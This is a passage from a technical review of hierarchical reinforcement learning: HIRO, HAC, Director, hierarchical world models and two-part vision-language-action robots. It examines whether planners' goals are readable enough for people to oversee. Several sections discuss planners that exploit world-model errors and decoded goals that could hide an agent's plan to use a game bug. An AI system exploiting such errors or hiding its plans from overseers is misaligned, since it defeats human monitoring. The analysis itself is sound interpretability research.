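In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) train the planner as if the controller were already perfect. When the controller misses a goal, their method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), replaces that goal in the planner's record with the state the controller reached. In the example, where the controller covers only 80% of each request, HAC would record a request for 5 as a goal of 4 and a move of 4. The planner then learns to issue 4, which is the useful place, but the robot stops at 3.2. HIRO's planner has the opposite fault, since it gets the robot to the useful place by issuing a goal for a different place.

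With rewriting alone, the planner's records contain only goals that the robot has reached, so the planner may greatly overestimate the value of distant goals. HAC therefore tests 30% of the planner's goals. During a test, the controller acts without the random noise it normally uses for exploration. If the controller misses the goal, the planner gets a reward of −H, where H is the number of steps allowed. H is generally 20 to 30 in two-level agents on the robotics tasks. An ordinary planner decision that doesn't complete the task gets a reward of −1.

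Suppose a goal counts as reached when the robot stops within half a metre of it. The 80% controller can reach only goals up to 2.5 metres away, so the penalty favours a series of short goals, with the robot stopping within half a metre of each. The penalty has less influence on goals that a better controller could reach. For those goals, Levy and colleagues expect the rewritten records to outweigh the penalties because the records are much more numerous.

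They also tried removing the tests, and the planners always learned to set goals that the controller could not reach in time. Penalising every miss, including those caused by exploration noise, made the planners too cautious. They set nearby goals, which meant longer sequences that took longer to learn. Both versions did significantly worse than the original. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, a 2018 description of the algorithm, adds that the planner may receive contradictory information when it is rewarded for a goal in one episode and penalised for the same goal in the next.

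HAC outperformed HIRO on all three robotics tasks where Levy and colleagues compared them, even though HIRO scored poorly in the table above when it used a rewriting rule similar to HAC's. Neither result isolates the effect of the rewriting, because HAC also tests its goals and uses hindsight relabelling at both levels, and the tasks were different.

Rewriting goals also fails to hide all of the controller's influence when other things in the environment move on their own. If a door is swinging shut, a slow controller may reach the right place after the door has closed. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) addresses this by fixing how long the controller has for each goal. Combined with hindsight rewriting, this removes the non-stationarity completely, provided the robot affects only the parts of the environment it directly controls.

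### Keeping goals nearby

An adjacency constraint limits the planner to goals that the robot could reach in the k steps before the next one. Zhang and colleagues take the temporal distance d from the current state to the goal, in steps, and subtract a penalty from the planner's objective:

η · max(d/k − 1, 0),

where η sets the strength. With k = 10, a goal eight steps away costs nothing and one fifteen steps away costs 0.5η. The target across the wall in the earlier grid example is one square away but takes eleven steps to reach, so it costs 0.1η.

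Calculating d exactly is usually impractical, so the method records which pairs of states the robot has travelled between within k steps, under both old and current versions of the controller. It then trains a network on these records to tell nearby goals from distant ones.

In a predictable environment, the constraint need not reduce performance, because every distant goal has a nearby substitute that produces the same actions. Where outcomes are partly random, *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds the possible loss. The constraint rules out very distant goals, but it doesn't remove the error in the worked example. If a good controller could cover 5 metres in ten steps, the planner may still set a goal of 5 metres to get a poor controller to move 4.

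Zhang and colleagues' system, HRAC, matched HIRO on a simple maze and beat it on their other tasks. It also beat a version that penalised the planner in HAC's style. Zhang and colleagues call HRAC's goals interpretable, but the example they show comes from a single run in a small grid world, where the agent must fetch a key and open a chest. That example is much weaker evidence than their measurements of learning speed.

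*State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2022) introduces SAGA and compares it with both systems. SAGA trains an extra network to distinguish the planner's new goals from goals corrected by HIRO's method, and trains the planner to make the two indistinguishable. The scores below are averages over ten runs of five million steps.

| Method | Ant Maze | Ant Maze, sparse reward | Ant Push | Ant Fall | Ant Gather (points) |
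|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 54% | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0.02 |
| HRAC | 83% | 75% | 6% | 11% | 2.19 |
| SAGA | 93% | 92% | 72% | 47% | 2.72 |

HIRO did far worse here than in its original paper, which trained for twice as long and reported the best policy instead of the final one. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor way to compare how each method affects performance. In this comparison, keeping goals nearby improved performance, and matching them to the current controller improved it further. But SAGA still aims for goals that fit the controller's present behaviour, so if the controller covers only 80% of the requested distance, the planner could still set goals beyond the intended destination.

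Restricting the planner to nearby goals is not a general solution. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2025) argue in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Guided Diffusional Subgoals* that limits on the goal space often fail to scale to more complex environments, and they still treat the changing controller as a key challenge.

### Measuring the gap between request and result

Success rates don't measure how far a goal is from the state the robot reaches, but two groups have measured this directly. Luo and colleagues divide the robot's final distance from its goal by its initial distance. If the robot starts 5 metres from the goal and stops 1 metre short, the ratio is 0.2. A ratio of zero means the robot reached the goal exactly.

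The ratio of remaining distance to starting distance is more suitable for training than for judging whether a person can read the goals literally. A robot that starts 10 metres from its goal and stops 3 metres short scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 for one that starts 5 metres away and stops 2 metres short. But a person who took both goals literally would be wrong by 3 metres in the first case and 2 metres in the second.

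Luo and colleagues added this ratio as a penalty when training both parts. Their agent outperformed HIRO, and its goals matched the states it reached more closely, so the gap can be narrowed without reducing performance. Removing the penalty from the planner did more harm than removing it from the controller. But the planner explored less when its penalty was too strong, and tended to set goals without accounting for the controller's abilities when the penalty was too weak.

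*Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) plots the average distance between requested and achieved goals on four navigation and manipulation tasks. Its method, DIPPER, trains the planner on comparisons between pairs of past attempts and favours goals that the controller is likely to reach. DIPPER kept the distance consistently low, and removing the preference for reachable goals lowered its success rate. It succeeded more often than HAC on three of the tasks, but less often on the maze, which was the easiest.

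A small gap can also be a bad sign. When Singh and colleagues made the preference for reachable goals too strong, the planner kept issuing trivial goals and failed to complete the task. A goal of staying still is perfectly accurate, but a reader can't use it to predict where the agent will eventually go.

An average gap also doesn't show whether the shortfall is steady or erratic. If the robot always covers 80% of the requested distance, a reader can multiply each goal by 0.8 and predict the result exactly. If it covers anywhere from 60% to 100%, the average shortfall may be the same, but the corrected prediction for a goal of 5 metres could be wrong by up to a metre in either direction.

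## Reading goals by decoding them into images

When goals are in metres, a person can compare the requested distance with the distance covered. Most learned goal vectors have no units, but a network called a decoder can turn them into images that show where the planner is directing the controller. Director, the 2022 system from Hafner and colleagues, can decode every goal it issues. Its decoded goals include a purple wall, a cave and a higher score in Pong.

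### How Director makes a goal

Director consists of a world model, a goal autoencoder, a planner and a controller, which all train at the same time.

The world model compresses past camera images and actions into a state, a list of 1,024 numbers. It learns to predict the next state and the reward, and it includes an image decoder that reconstructs the current camera image from the state. Reconstruction errors help train the whole model, which pushes the state to retain what the camera can see. The same decoder later turns goals into images.

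The goal autoencoder narrows the planner's choices to 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, combinations of codes. Its encoder describes each state by picking one of eight codes in each of eight groups, and its decoder is trained to turn that combination back into 1,024 numbers close to the original state.

1. The planner observes the current state and picks one code in each group.
2. The goal decoder turns the eight codes into a goal vector g of 1,024 continuous numbers.
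3. The controller receives g and the current state, and chooses an action at each of the next eight steps.
4. The planner picks a new set of codes, whether or not the controller has reached g.

The image decoder can turn g into a picture at any point, but neither the planner nor the controller uses the picture.

The planner's reward is the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching states that the goal autoencoder reconstructs badly, which tend to be unfamiliar. Some goals therefore serve exploration instead of the task, and you can't tell which from the decoded images.

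The world model also generates short sequences of predicted states, and both policies train on them. Because the current planner and controller choose the goals and actions in these sequences, Director doesn't need HIRO's correction for old records. But its planner can still learn to issue a goal of 5 metres to get a movement of 4 metres. Hafner and colleagues list this as a limitation of the design, in which the planner has no information that its choices correspond to states.

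### The controller's reward

In the standard version of Director, the controller's only reward is the similarity between the goal g and the next state s:

(g/m)·(s/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖.

Hafner and colleagues' max-cosine reward divides both vectors by the length of the longer one, then takes their dot product by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, multiplied by the shorter length and divided by the longer one.

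Suppose g is (3,4) and s is (6,8). Their lengths are 5 and 10, so m is 10 and the max-cosine reward is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. Ordinary cosine would give 1, because both vectors point in the same direction. Under ordinary cosine, the controller would have an incentive to stay near the all-zero state, where a tiny change is enough to point in any direction and satisfy any goal. Max-cosine gives the full reward of 1 only when s equals g.

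The researchers also tested other rewards. For g = (3,4), the formulas give these values:

| Reward | s = (3,4), the goal itself | s = (6,8), twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Max-cosine | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary cosine | 1 | 1 |
| Inner product, g·s | 25 | 50 |
| Inner product divided by ‖g‖² | 1 | 2 |
| Minus the distance | 0 | −5 |

Max-cosine and the two inner-product rewards all performed well across the test tasks, even though both inner-product rewards are higher for overshooting the goal than for reaching it. An agent can therefore succeed at its task without its controller aiming for the exact state shown in the decoded image.

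HIRO's reward, the negative distance between state and goal, did substantially worse. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the planner benefits from being able to set an entry of the goal to zero, because an inner product then ignores that entry of the state. If g is (3,4,0) and s is (3,4,2), the inner product is 25, the same as if the third entry of s were 0, while the negative distance drops from 0 to -2. Max-cosine falls in between. It drops from 1 to 25/29, or about 0.86, because the third entry makes s longer.

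If this explanation is right, Director's goals leave some parts of the state partly unspecified. The image decoder still draws a complete scene, without marking those parts. In one task in DMLab, a set of 3D mazes, the controller reached the balloons in the decoded goals regardless of the wall textures. A person looking at one of those pictures couldn't have known that the balloon mattered and the walls didn't. The researchers suggest adding masks to the goals.

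### Mazes and pin pads

HIRO's four-legged robot was given its coordinates, whereas Director's robot had only its joint readings and a first-person camera with 64 by 64 pixels, in mazes whose walls had different colours. It received a reward only while touching a target object. Across five training runs per maze, Director learned to reach the target reliably in all four mazes. DreamerV2, an agent with a similar world model but a single policy, succeeded only in the smallest maze. Plan2Explore, which adds an exploration bonus to a single policy, often flipped the robot onto its back and did not consistently solve even the smallest maze.

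In the Visual Pin Pad tasks, the agent moves a black square over coloured pads and scores 10 points for stepping on all of them in the right order, with nothing for a partial sequence. Director found the order with three, four, five and six pads. DreamerV2 sometimes found it with three but failed with more. Plan2Explore earned some reward with four, struggled with five and failed with six.

The two-part design does not explain all of this. When Hafner and colleagues removed the planner's exploration bonus, Director failed to learn the maze task they tested.

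Director also learned a wide range of Atari games and simulated movement tasks with a controller that never received the task reward. Also giving the controller that reward closed the remaining performance gap with DreamerV2. This version has the same drawback for oversight as Vezhnevets and colleagues' system, because its controller can pursue the reward directly.

### What the decoded goals showed

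In a medium-sized maze, the decoded goals showed a purple wall in the middle, then the target object, then the brown wall behind it. Anyone who knew the maze could follow the route from these pictures. In the largest maze, Hafner and colleagues again saw a series of walls in different colours. Goals in other environments specified much less.

| Environment | Decoded goal | What the picture leaves open |
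|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a survival game | More wood, stone or tools in the inventory display; a cave; at nightfall, a small cave or an island | Where to find the materials; what the cave is for |
| Walker, a two-legged robot | A forward-leaning pose with both feet off the ground, over a shifting floor pattern | How the legs should move, and how fast |
| Pong | A higher score at the top of the screen | How to win the points |
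| DMLab, collecting one object repeatedly | The animation that plays when the agent collects the object | The route to the object |

The Pong goal is easy to read but barely helps predict the agent's next move. It shows that the agent is trying to score, which anyone who knows the rules already expects. The controller makes every decision about where to place the paddle, so the goal reveals no more about the agent's tactics than the score display does. Hafner and colleagues found that the planner often uses such goals when the controller can learn the task easily.

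In the maze, the planner issued fewer intermediate goals later in training, when the controller could reach more distant places. A more capable controller can therefore leave people with a less detailed plan to read.

The pictures from Pong, Crafter and this DMLab task all show a sign of success, such as a number on a display or an animation, but not how the agent should produce it. If a bug in Pong let the agent raise its score without winning a rally, the decoded goal would look the same whether the agent planned to use the bug or to play properly.

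The planner's reason for choosing the goal in a picture is also partly a matter of interpretation. The researchers describe the caves and islands at nightfall in Crafter as places to hide from monsters. That is plausible, since monsters appear at night, but the planner also sends the agent to caves to find stone and coal. The picture of a cave is the same in both cases, so the viewer has to infer the reason.

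### Why the goals were readable

An image decoder alone does not make goals readable. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues removed the goal autoencoder and let the planner choose all 1,024 numbers in each goal directly. They reported that the decoded goals became completely uninterpretable. The agent failed in many environments, especially those with rare rewards, but did surprisingly well in some others.

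Director's goals are therefore readable because of its discrete bottleneck, the eight groups of codes between the planner and the goal vector. The bottleneck probably has this effect because the goal decoder learned to reproduce real states, so its outputs tend to resemble them. Without the bottleneck, the planner can issue any vector that makes the controller do something useful, and most lists of 1,024 numbers don't correspond to any scene. This version still worked in some environments, which is further evidence that an agent can perform well with unreadable goals.

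The bottleneck makes strange goals less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the planner can combine the codes in any way, including combinations that no real state produced.

### Pictures of states that cannot exist

A decoder learns from real states, so it may draw a realistic scene even when the goal vector is unlike any of them. For example, suppose a world model describes a robot in a corridor with two numbers that both record its position, so every real state has the form (x, x). A decoder that averages the two numbers draws every real state perfectly, but it also draws (2, 8) as a robot at position 5, even though no real state has two different numbers.

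If the planner issues the goal (2,8), the decoder averages the two numbers and draws the robot at position 5. But Director's reward for this goal is highest near position 5.8, where it is about 0.86, compared with about 0.74 at position 5. The picture looks normal, so a person looking at it couldn't tell that the reward sends the controller about 0.8 metres past the position shown.

An engineer could catch this error by encoding the picture again, which would give (5,5), far from (2,8). The check is harder in Director because its states also contain information that a single image cannot show, such as speed. A robot standing still in a forward-leaning pose and one running through the same pose can produce the same image. Hafner and colleagues think the Walker goals probably include a high forward speed, since the states can contain velocities, but they infer this from the design and don't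 measure it. Someone could test this by training a small network to predict speed from real states and then applying it to the goals.

### Inspecting episodes and testing predictions

Hafner and colleagues call Director's decisions interpretable because people can look at the decoded goals. To support this, they inspected episodes themselves, compared the goals with what the agent did, and described the strategy they saw. This is good evidence that the goals often contain recognisable objects and poses, but weaker evidence that the goals help people anticipate behaviour, because a picture is easy to explain after seeing what happened next. The paper's ethics checklist marks the questions about human participants as not applicable.

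A direct test would be to pause an episode and ask people to predict what the agent will do next. One group would see only the camera image, while another would also see the decoded goal. If the goals are useful, the second group should predict more accurately. The episodes should include failures, since that is when an overseer most needs a warning. In Pong, seeing the decoded goal would probably barely improve people's predictions.

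People in such a test would need to know that a decoded goal does not predict the next eight steps. Director's planner can choose goals much further away, and often learns to choose the most distant ones the controller can reach. As with HIRO's distant goals, a reader may learn only which direction the agent is heading.

Hafner and colleagues claim only that the decoded goals may help people audit failures afterwards, and may support intervention in some situations if a person or a program is monitoring them. Auditing afterwards seems much more realistic for a person, because the maze robot acts 50 times a second and gets a new goal every eight steps. A full episode of 3,000 steps contains 375 goals, each lasting 0.16 seconds, so only a program could check each one in time to intervene.

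### Hierarchical world models in 2026

In Director, the planner and controller are learned policies. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) replaces both with searches. Its method, HWM, has one world model that predicts over long intervals and another over short ones. Both models use the same internal states, so the search with the short-interval model can directly use a state predicted by the long-interval model as its subgoal.

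A person gives the system an image of the desired final scene. The planner tries many sequences of macro-actions, which are short codes that each stand for a series of movements, and keeps the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to that scene. The first predicted state in this sequence becomes the subgoal. The controller then searches for individual actions that should lead to the subgoal, carries out the first few, and returns control to the planner.

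This gives the goal vector a more literal meaning than in HIRO or Director, because no task reward trains the planner to favour inaccurate goals that happen to work. The planner's subgoal is a prediction of a state on the way to the final scene, but the prediction may be wrong, and the controller may not be able to reach that state.

| Task | Short-interval model only | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot arm: pick up and place a cup | 0% | 70% |
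| Real robot arm: pick up and place a box | 0% | 60% |
| Real robot arm: open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Simulation: push a T-shaped block, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Simulation: cross an unfamiliar maze, longest routes | 44% | 83% |

Picking up a cup is hard for a single search because the arm must first move away from its final pose to reach the cup. When the researchers manually supplied a picture of the grasp as a subgoal, the single search succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. So the short-interval model could control the arm well enough, and mainly lacked a good subgoal.

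HWM's image decoder plays a different role from Director's. The researchers trained it separately, on encoded images of real scenes, and use it only to visualise the results. Its errors don't affect the robot's behaviour, so success on the task doesn't show that the pictures are accurate.

The sharpness of a decoded subgoal is also a poor guide to its quality. Macro-actions with fewer numbers gave blurrier images, but these often still showed the direction of movement and whether the gripper touched the object, which was enough for planning. Macro-actions with more numbers allowed valid plans whose subgoals the controller struggled to reach. Four numbers worked best on the robot arm. Most of HWM's remaining failures on the arm were near misses or errors in perception, such as misjudged depth. A person would also have trouble judging depth in the decoded subgoals, because a single-camera image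 can show a gripper apparently touching a cup when the gripper is slightly in front of it.

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) replaced HWM's high-level search with a small network. The network takes the current state and the final goal and produces the input that the long-interval model needs to predict a subgoal. It learns from recordings, and its training keeps the predicted states close to the states that followed. Success rose from 51% to 70% in moving a cube, from 72% to 100% in a four-room navigation task and from 35% to 71% in a maze with a four-legged robot. Both methods scored 49% on the block-pushing task. The complete system ran 1.3 to 4.4 times as fast.

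HWM's search compares many candidate plans, and an engineer could record the rejected ones as well as the chosen one. The new planner's small network produces a single plan, so an engineer can read only the chosen subgoal and the states predicted after it.

Xiang and Liu also tried a planner that needs no learning. It draws a straight line between the internal vectors of the current state and the final goal, and uses evenly spaced points along the line as subgoals. This succeeded in less than 5% of trials on every task, so a vector between two meaningful vectors is not necessarily a useful goal. Some of these points may not correspond to any real scene, and others may correspond to scenes the agent cannot reach directly, such as a position behind a wall. The success rates alone can't show how much each problem contributed.

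### Planners that exploit errors in the world model

A planner that searches widely may find the inputs for which its world model is most wrong. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024), in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, identify this as the central obstacle to their two-level system, which did not outperform traditional methods. Their planner issues abstract actions, which are meant to be compressed versions of real action sequences, but it can also issue ones that no real sequence would produce. The world model has never trained on these, so its predictions for them are unreliable. It wrongly predicts a high reward for some of them, and training then reinforces the planner's use of those.

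In that system, each predicted goal is a state of the world model one level down, and decoders can turn it into a camera image level by level. If the prediction is false, the decoded image shows a future that will not happen. In the corridor example, the vector and the picture differed by accident. Here the planner has an incentive to find mismatches between the predicted state and reality, so goals with false predictions could be much more common than chance would suggest.

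In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed their planner to avoid this problem. Their system, ID-WM, uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. Given the current state and a list of random numbers, the model generates a state the agent could reach within 25 steps. The planner searches over the random numbers, so ideally every option it considers is a realistic nearby state.

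Even this planner selected unrealistic changes of state, by choosing extreme random numbers that the diffusion model had rarely or never received in training. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise any number above 2 or below −2. The penalty consistently raised the success rate. This is fairly good indirect evidence that unconstrained planners issue unrealistic goals, although it doesn't show how those goals would look to a person.

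When both agents received positions and angles instead of images, ID-WM succeeded in 77% of block-pushing trials with random start and goal positions, compared with 21% for a single-level planner. With camera images, ID-WM succeeded in only 26% of trials.

ID-WM's advantage over HWM is uncertain. With camera images and a goal 75 steps away, Zhou and colleagues report 50% for ID-WM and 14% for HWM. But they had to rebuild this version of HWM because its code was not public, and the original HWM paper reports 61% at the same distance. The two papers used different planning settings, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

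ID-WM's subgoals show how the agent plans to reach a goal, which the final goal alone cannot. In one example, the planner found two ways to bring the T-shaped block into the same final position, one turning it clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and both worked. The sequence of subgoals made the direction obvious. In the published example from the camera version, the decoded subgoals also progress steadily towards the target, without any malformed scenes. But that version had a 26% success rate on random camera goals, so an orderly sequence of images is weak evidence that a plan will work.

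### What higher levels leave out

HWM uses the same kind of internal state at both levels, whereas *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) lets each level learn its own. Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below, and training encourages it to keep only what it can predict at that distance. In a maze with a four-legged robot, success rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four.

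Goals decoded at the lowest level show both the robot's position and the pose of its legs. At the highest level, the position and the maze remain clear but the legs are blurred, because they swing too quickly to predict over long intervals. This blur reflects the goal more accurately than Director's sharp wall textures do, since the top-level goal barely specifies the pose of the legs.

A decoded image can be blurry because the internal state lacks detail or because the decoder is poor, and a person looking at the image cannot tell which. Zhang, Terver and colleagues checked by training small networks to recover particular facts from the internal states at each level. Recovery of the robot's position stayed accurate at every level, while recovery of its body pose got worse from one level to the next. This is stronger evidence than the images because it gives an error for each quantity and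 doesn't depend on the quality of an image decoder.

Higher levels don't always discard details in this way. The effect appeared where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others, as in the maze. It was weak in the object-manipulation tasks, where the parts changed at more similar speeds. The same training method can therefore produce top-level goals that omit the robot's pose in one environment and retain it in another.

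The omitted detail may also matter to people. In a four-room navigation task, a second object drifts and occasionally jumps to a random place. It fades from the decoded images at higher levels, while the agent remains visible. The object was only a distraction in that task, but a person or pet moving unpredictably near a robot might fade from its top-level goals for the same reason. A better image decoder would not solve this, because the goal vector itself would contain little information about where the person or pet was.

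## Goal vectors taken from inside a language model

Director's goals are states of a world model, so the decoder that reconstructs camera images can also render the goals as images. Many newer robots instead take their goal vectors from a vision-language model, a large network trained on internet images and text that normally produces words. These vectors don't come with an image decoder, but the model has a vocabulary, so a person can try to read them as words.

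Engineers use this design mainly for speed. Large models can interpret unfamiliar instructions but run slowly. *OPENHELIX* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites a robot model with 55 billion parameters that ran at one to three steps per second, while small controllers run at about 50. The large model therefore sets the goals and a small network chooses the movements. Robot policies built on a vision-language model are called vision-language-action models (VLAs). Many papers on two-part VLAs call the planner System 2 and the controller System 1.

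A vision-language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. The model normally uses the last layer's hidden state to choose the next token. In these robots, the controller receives a hidden state as its goal vector.

### Helix

Figure's *Helix*, announced in 2025, controls the upper body of a humanoid robot. Its planner is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times per second. The planner takes a camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and a command such as "Pick up the desert item", and outputs a single goal vector. The controller has 80 million parameters and acts 200 times per second, so it takes 22 to 29 actions for each new vector.

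Figure trained the planner and controller together on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating the robots. A separate model processed each clip and generated an instruction that would have led to the recorded actions, a form of hindsight relabelling in words. Training reduced the difference between the controller's actions and the recorded ones, and the error signal passed back through the goal vector to adjust the planner.

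This training doesn't tie Helix's vector to a future state. Unlike HIRO's goals, the vector isn't a place or pose the robot can reach, so an engineer can't measure how far the robot is from reaching it. The vector's only meaning is its effect on the controller, as in Dayan and Hinton's view of commands.

The controller also receives the same camera images as the planner, and more often. The vector therefore only has to supply what the controller can't infer from them, which may be little more than the command. Figure describes the vector as containing all the task-relevant meaning, but its announcement reports no test of the vector's contents.

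Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from 2026, extends the design to the whole body and adds a third network below the controller. This network handles balance, has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times per second. The controller now sends it target positions for the joints 200 times per second, so there are two places where one part of the system sends commands to another. An engineer can read the joint targets directly because they are physical quantities, but each lasts only five milliseconds. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order, which amounts to about 48,000 sets of joint targets. The planner's vectors are fewer and concern larger steps, such as carrying bowls to a counter, but they have no units or labels.

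### A token that stands for the goal

*From LLMs to Actions* (2024) introduced a method called Latent Codes as Bridges, which Cui and colleagues credit as the first two-part VLA. The method extends the language model's vocabulary with an action token that doesn't correspond to any word. The planner writes a short description of the action followed by this token, and the last layer's hidden state at the token becomes the goal vector.

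*From LLMs to Actions* gives two reasons against having the planner send the controller only a description in words. Some tasks, such as a dance routine, don't break down into steps that are easy to describe. Language also makes it harder to train the whole system on robot data, because a choice between words has no gradient that training can follow back into the planner. A continuous vector does have one, since a small change in its numbers produces a small change in the controller's error.

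Latent Codes as Bridges also includes a training term that pulls the goal vector towards a standard text encoder's vector for the instruction. This keeps the goal vector close to the inputs that a ready-made controller can already use. It also pushes the vector to resemble the instruction, whatever the camera shows.

The planner in *A Dual Process VLA* (Han, Kim and Jang, 2024) runs once per instruction. It computes a vector of 4,096 numbers from the instruction and the first camera image, and the controller uses that vector until the instruction changes. The vector can't reflect anything that happens after that image, so the controller has to handle all later changes with its own cameras. Across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, this system succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the same type of controller with an ordinary text encoder. When Han and colleagues took the vector from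 different positions in the text, success ranged from 49.0% to 54.3%.

### What OpenHelix measured

Figure has not released Helix's code, and Cui and colleagues built OpenHelix partly to let other researchers study this kind of system.

1. The planner, a 7-billion-parameter model called LLaVA, takes a camera image, the instruction and a special action token placed directly after it.
2. The last layer's hidden state at that token, a list of 4,096 numbers, becomes the goal vector.
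3. A linear layer turns these into 512 numbers, each a weighted sum of the originals.
4. The controller combines the 512 numbers with its own 3D view of the scene and the state of the arm. It starts from a random movement and removes the noise step by step until a usable one remains.

The language model itself never changes. Training adjusts only the new token's input vector, the linear layer and the controller.

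The linear layer has to be trained before the controller is adjusted. The controller had already learned to work with a different text encoder, so a new linear layer with random weights sends it meaningless numbers, even though the language model's hidden state may contain all the right information. Cui and colleagues therefore train only the token and the linear layer for the first 2,000 steps, and then start adjusting the controller as well. When they skipped the first stage, success was 0% on every task, whichever of three methods they used to adapt the language model.

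They tested the system on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark in which a robot arm gets five instructions in a row. The score is the average number it completes before its first failure. They compared updating the goal vector at every controller step with updating it every 60 steps. No task could last longer than 60 steps, so in the second case the planner ran only once per task and the vector stayed fixed. Performance barely changed, even when the objects moved during the task.

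| Version, tested on 1,000 sequences | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone, with its own text encoder | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the language model as planner | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| Plus an extra training task, vector updated every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| Plus an extra training task, vector updated every 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

With standard instructions, adding a 7-billion-parameter planner raised the average by only 0.03 tasks. It helped more when the instructions used unfamiliar wording. So in these tests the planner probably helped mainly by encoding the instruction better. The instruction doesn't change during a task, and that alone could explain why frequent updates made no difference.

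The extra training task is to predict the arm's next movement from the goal vector, including the arm's position, its rotation and whether the gripper is open. Good predictions are possible only if the vector contains information about the scene. In an ablation, a test that changes one component at a time, adding this task raised the average from 3.45 to 4.01. But the ablations used only 100 sequences, and the published success rates imply a standard error of nearly 0.2 for each average. In the full test, the gain was only 0.15.

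The extra task also casts doubt on Cui and colleagues' suspicion that frequent updates made no difference because the vector contained little visual information. After they trained the vector to contain more, updating it six times as often still gained only 0.01. The controller has its own view of the scene, so it may not need fresh visual information from the planner. In a separate test without the language model, the controller grasped moving objects in 46% to 84% of trials, depending on how they moved.

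### Reading a vector by its nearest words

To find out what the vector contained, Cui and colleagues compared it with the vectors for individual words. A language model stores a vector u for every token in its vocabulary. In the usual version of this method, a word's score for the hidden state h is the dot product u·h. The model uses the same calculation to choose its next word. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the highest-scoring words are the "nearest" ones.

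In the published example, the robot has to deal with a blue block that keeps moving to the left. The ten words nearest the vector mostly named the target object, the action and the spatial relation in the instruction, along with some noise. They hardly changed as the block moved. "Right" had a higher probability than "left" whichever way the arm was moving. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because "right" can also mean "correct". They conclude that the vector mainly summarises the instruction and barely responds to the scene.

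The word lists are decent evidence that the vector is associated with the instruction, but they don't show which part of the vector the controller uses. For example, suppose vectors have two numbers, with "push" at (1,0) and "lift" at (−1,0), so the nearest word depends only on the first number. Suppose also that the linear layer discards the first number and multiplies the second by 10.

| Goal vector | Nearest word | What the controller receives |
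|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.1) | push | 1 |
| (4, −0.1) | push | −1 |
| (−4, 0.1) | lift | 1 |

The first two vectors have the same nearest word but could send the arm in opposite directions, while the first and third produce the same behaviour even though their nearest words are opposites. OpenHelix's linear layer reduces the goal vector from 4,096 numbers to 512, so the vector can change in at least 3,584 independent directions without affecting the controller. Some of the information that determines the nearest words may lie in those directions.

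The instruction's words would probably appear in the list anyway, because the action token comes directly after the instruction and the hidden state at that point normally helps the model continue the sentence. A list of words is also a poor way to detect a position. No single word means "12 centimetres from the left edge", so a vector could track the block precisely without any change in its nearest words. A better test would be to train a small network to predict the block's coordinates from the vector.

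Experiments on other VLAs show that a model can contain an instruction without relying on it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that simple predictors could recover the instruction from the internal activity of all five VLAs they studied, but four of the five gave it less weight than the camera image whenever the scene revealed the goal. With an empty instruction, one model completed 96% of trials on a set of tasks where the scene made the target clear, but only 12% on a set where several goals were possible. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, an October 2026 study of two VLAs, also reports that sensitivity to changes in the language differs between models.

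Another ablation by Cui and colleagues complicates the claim that the OpenHelix vector carries only text. When they removed the planner's camera image, the average fell from 3.45 to 1.77 tasks. The drop shows that the image affects the vector, and they take it as evidence that the planner had not simply become a text encoder.

But the drop doesn't show that the vector describes the scene. The controller alone, with a text encoder that had no access to the image, averaged 3.27 in the full test, so a goal based only on text can be enough to score much higher than 1.77. LLaVA may produce less suitable hidden states without an image, for reasons unrelated to where the block is. Giving the planner an image of a *different* scene would help separate these explanations. If success stayed high, the planner would need some image but not the details of the current one.

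### Replacing the vector with coarse movements

Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Libra-VLA*, object that systems such as OpenHelix connect their two parts with "black-box latent vectors", which make the information passing between them hard to interpret. In their own system, the planner sends the controller a rough version of the movement itself. It divides each dimension of the movement, such as motion along one axis, into N equal bins and outputs a bin number:

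bin = ⌊(a + 1)/2 × N⌋,

where a is the movement on a scale from −1 to 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. A movement of exactly 1 goes in the top bin. With ten bins, a movement of 0.34 gives 6.7, which rounds down to bin 6. This bin covers movements from 0.2 to 0.4, and the controller works out the exact value from its own camera input. The planner normally issues bins for ten steps at a time.

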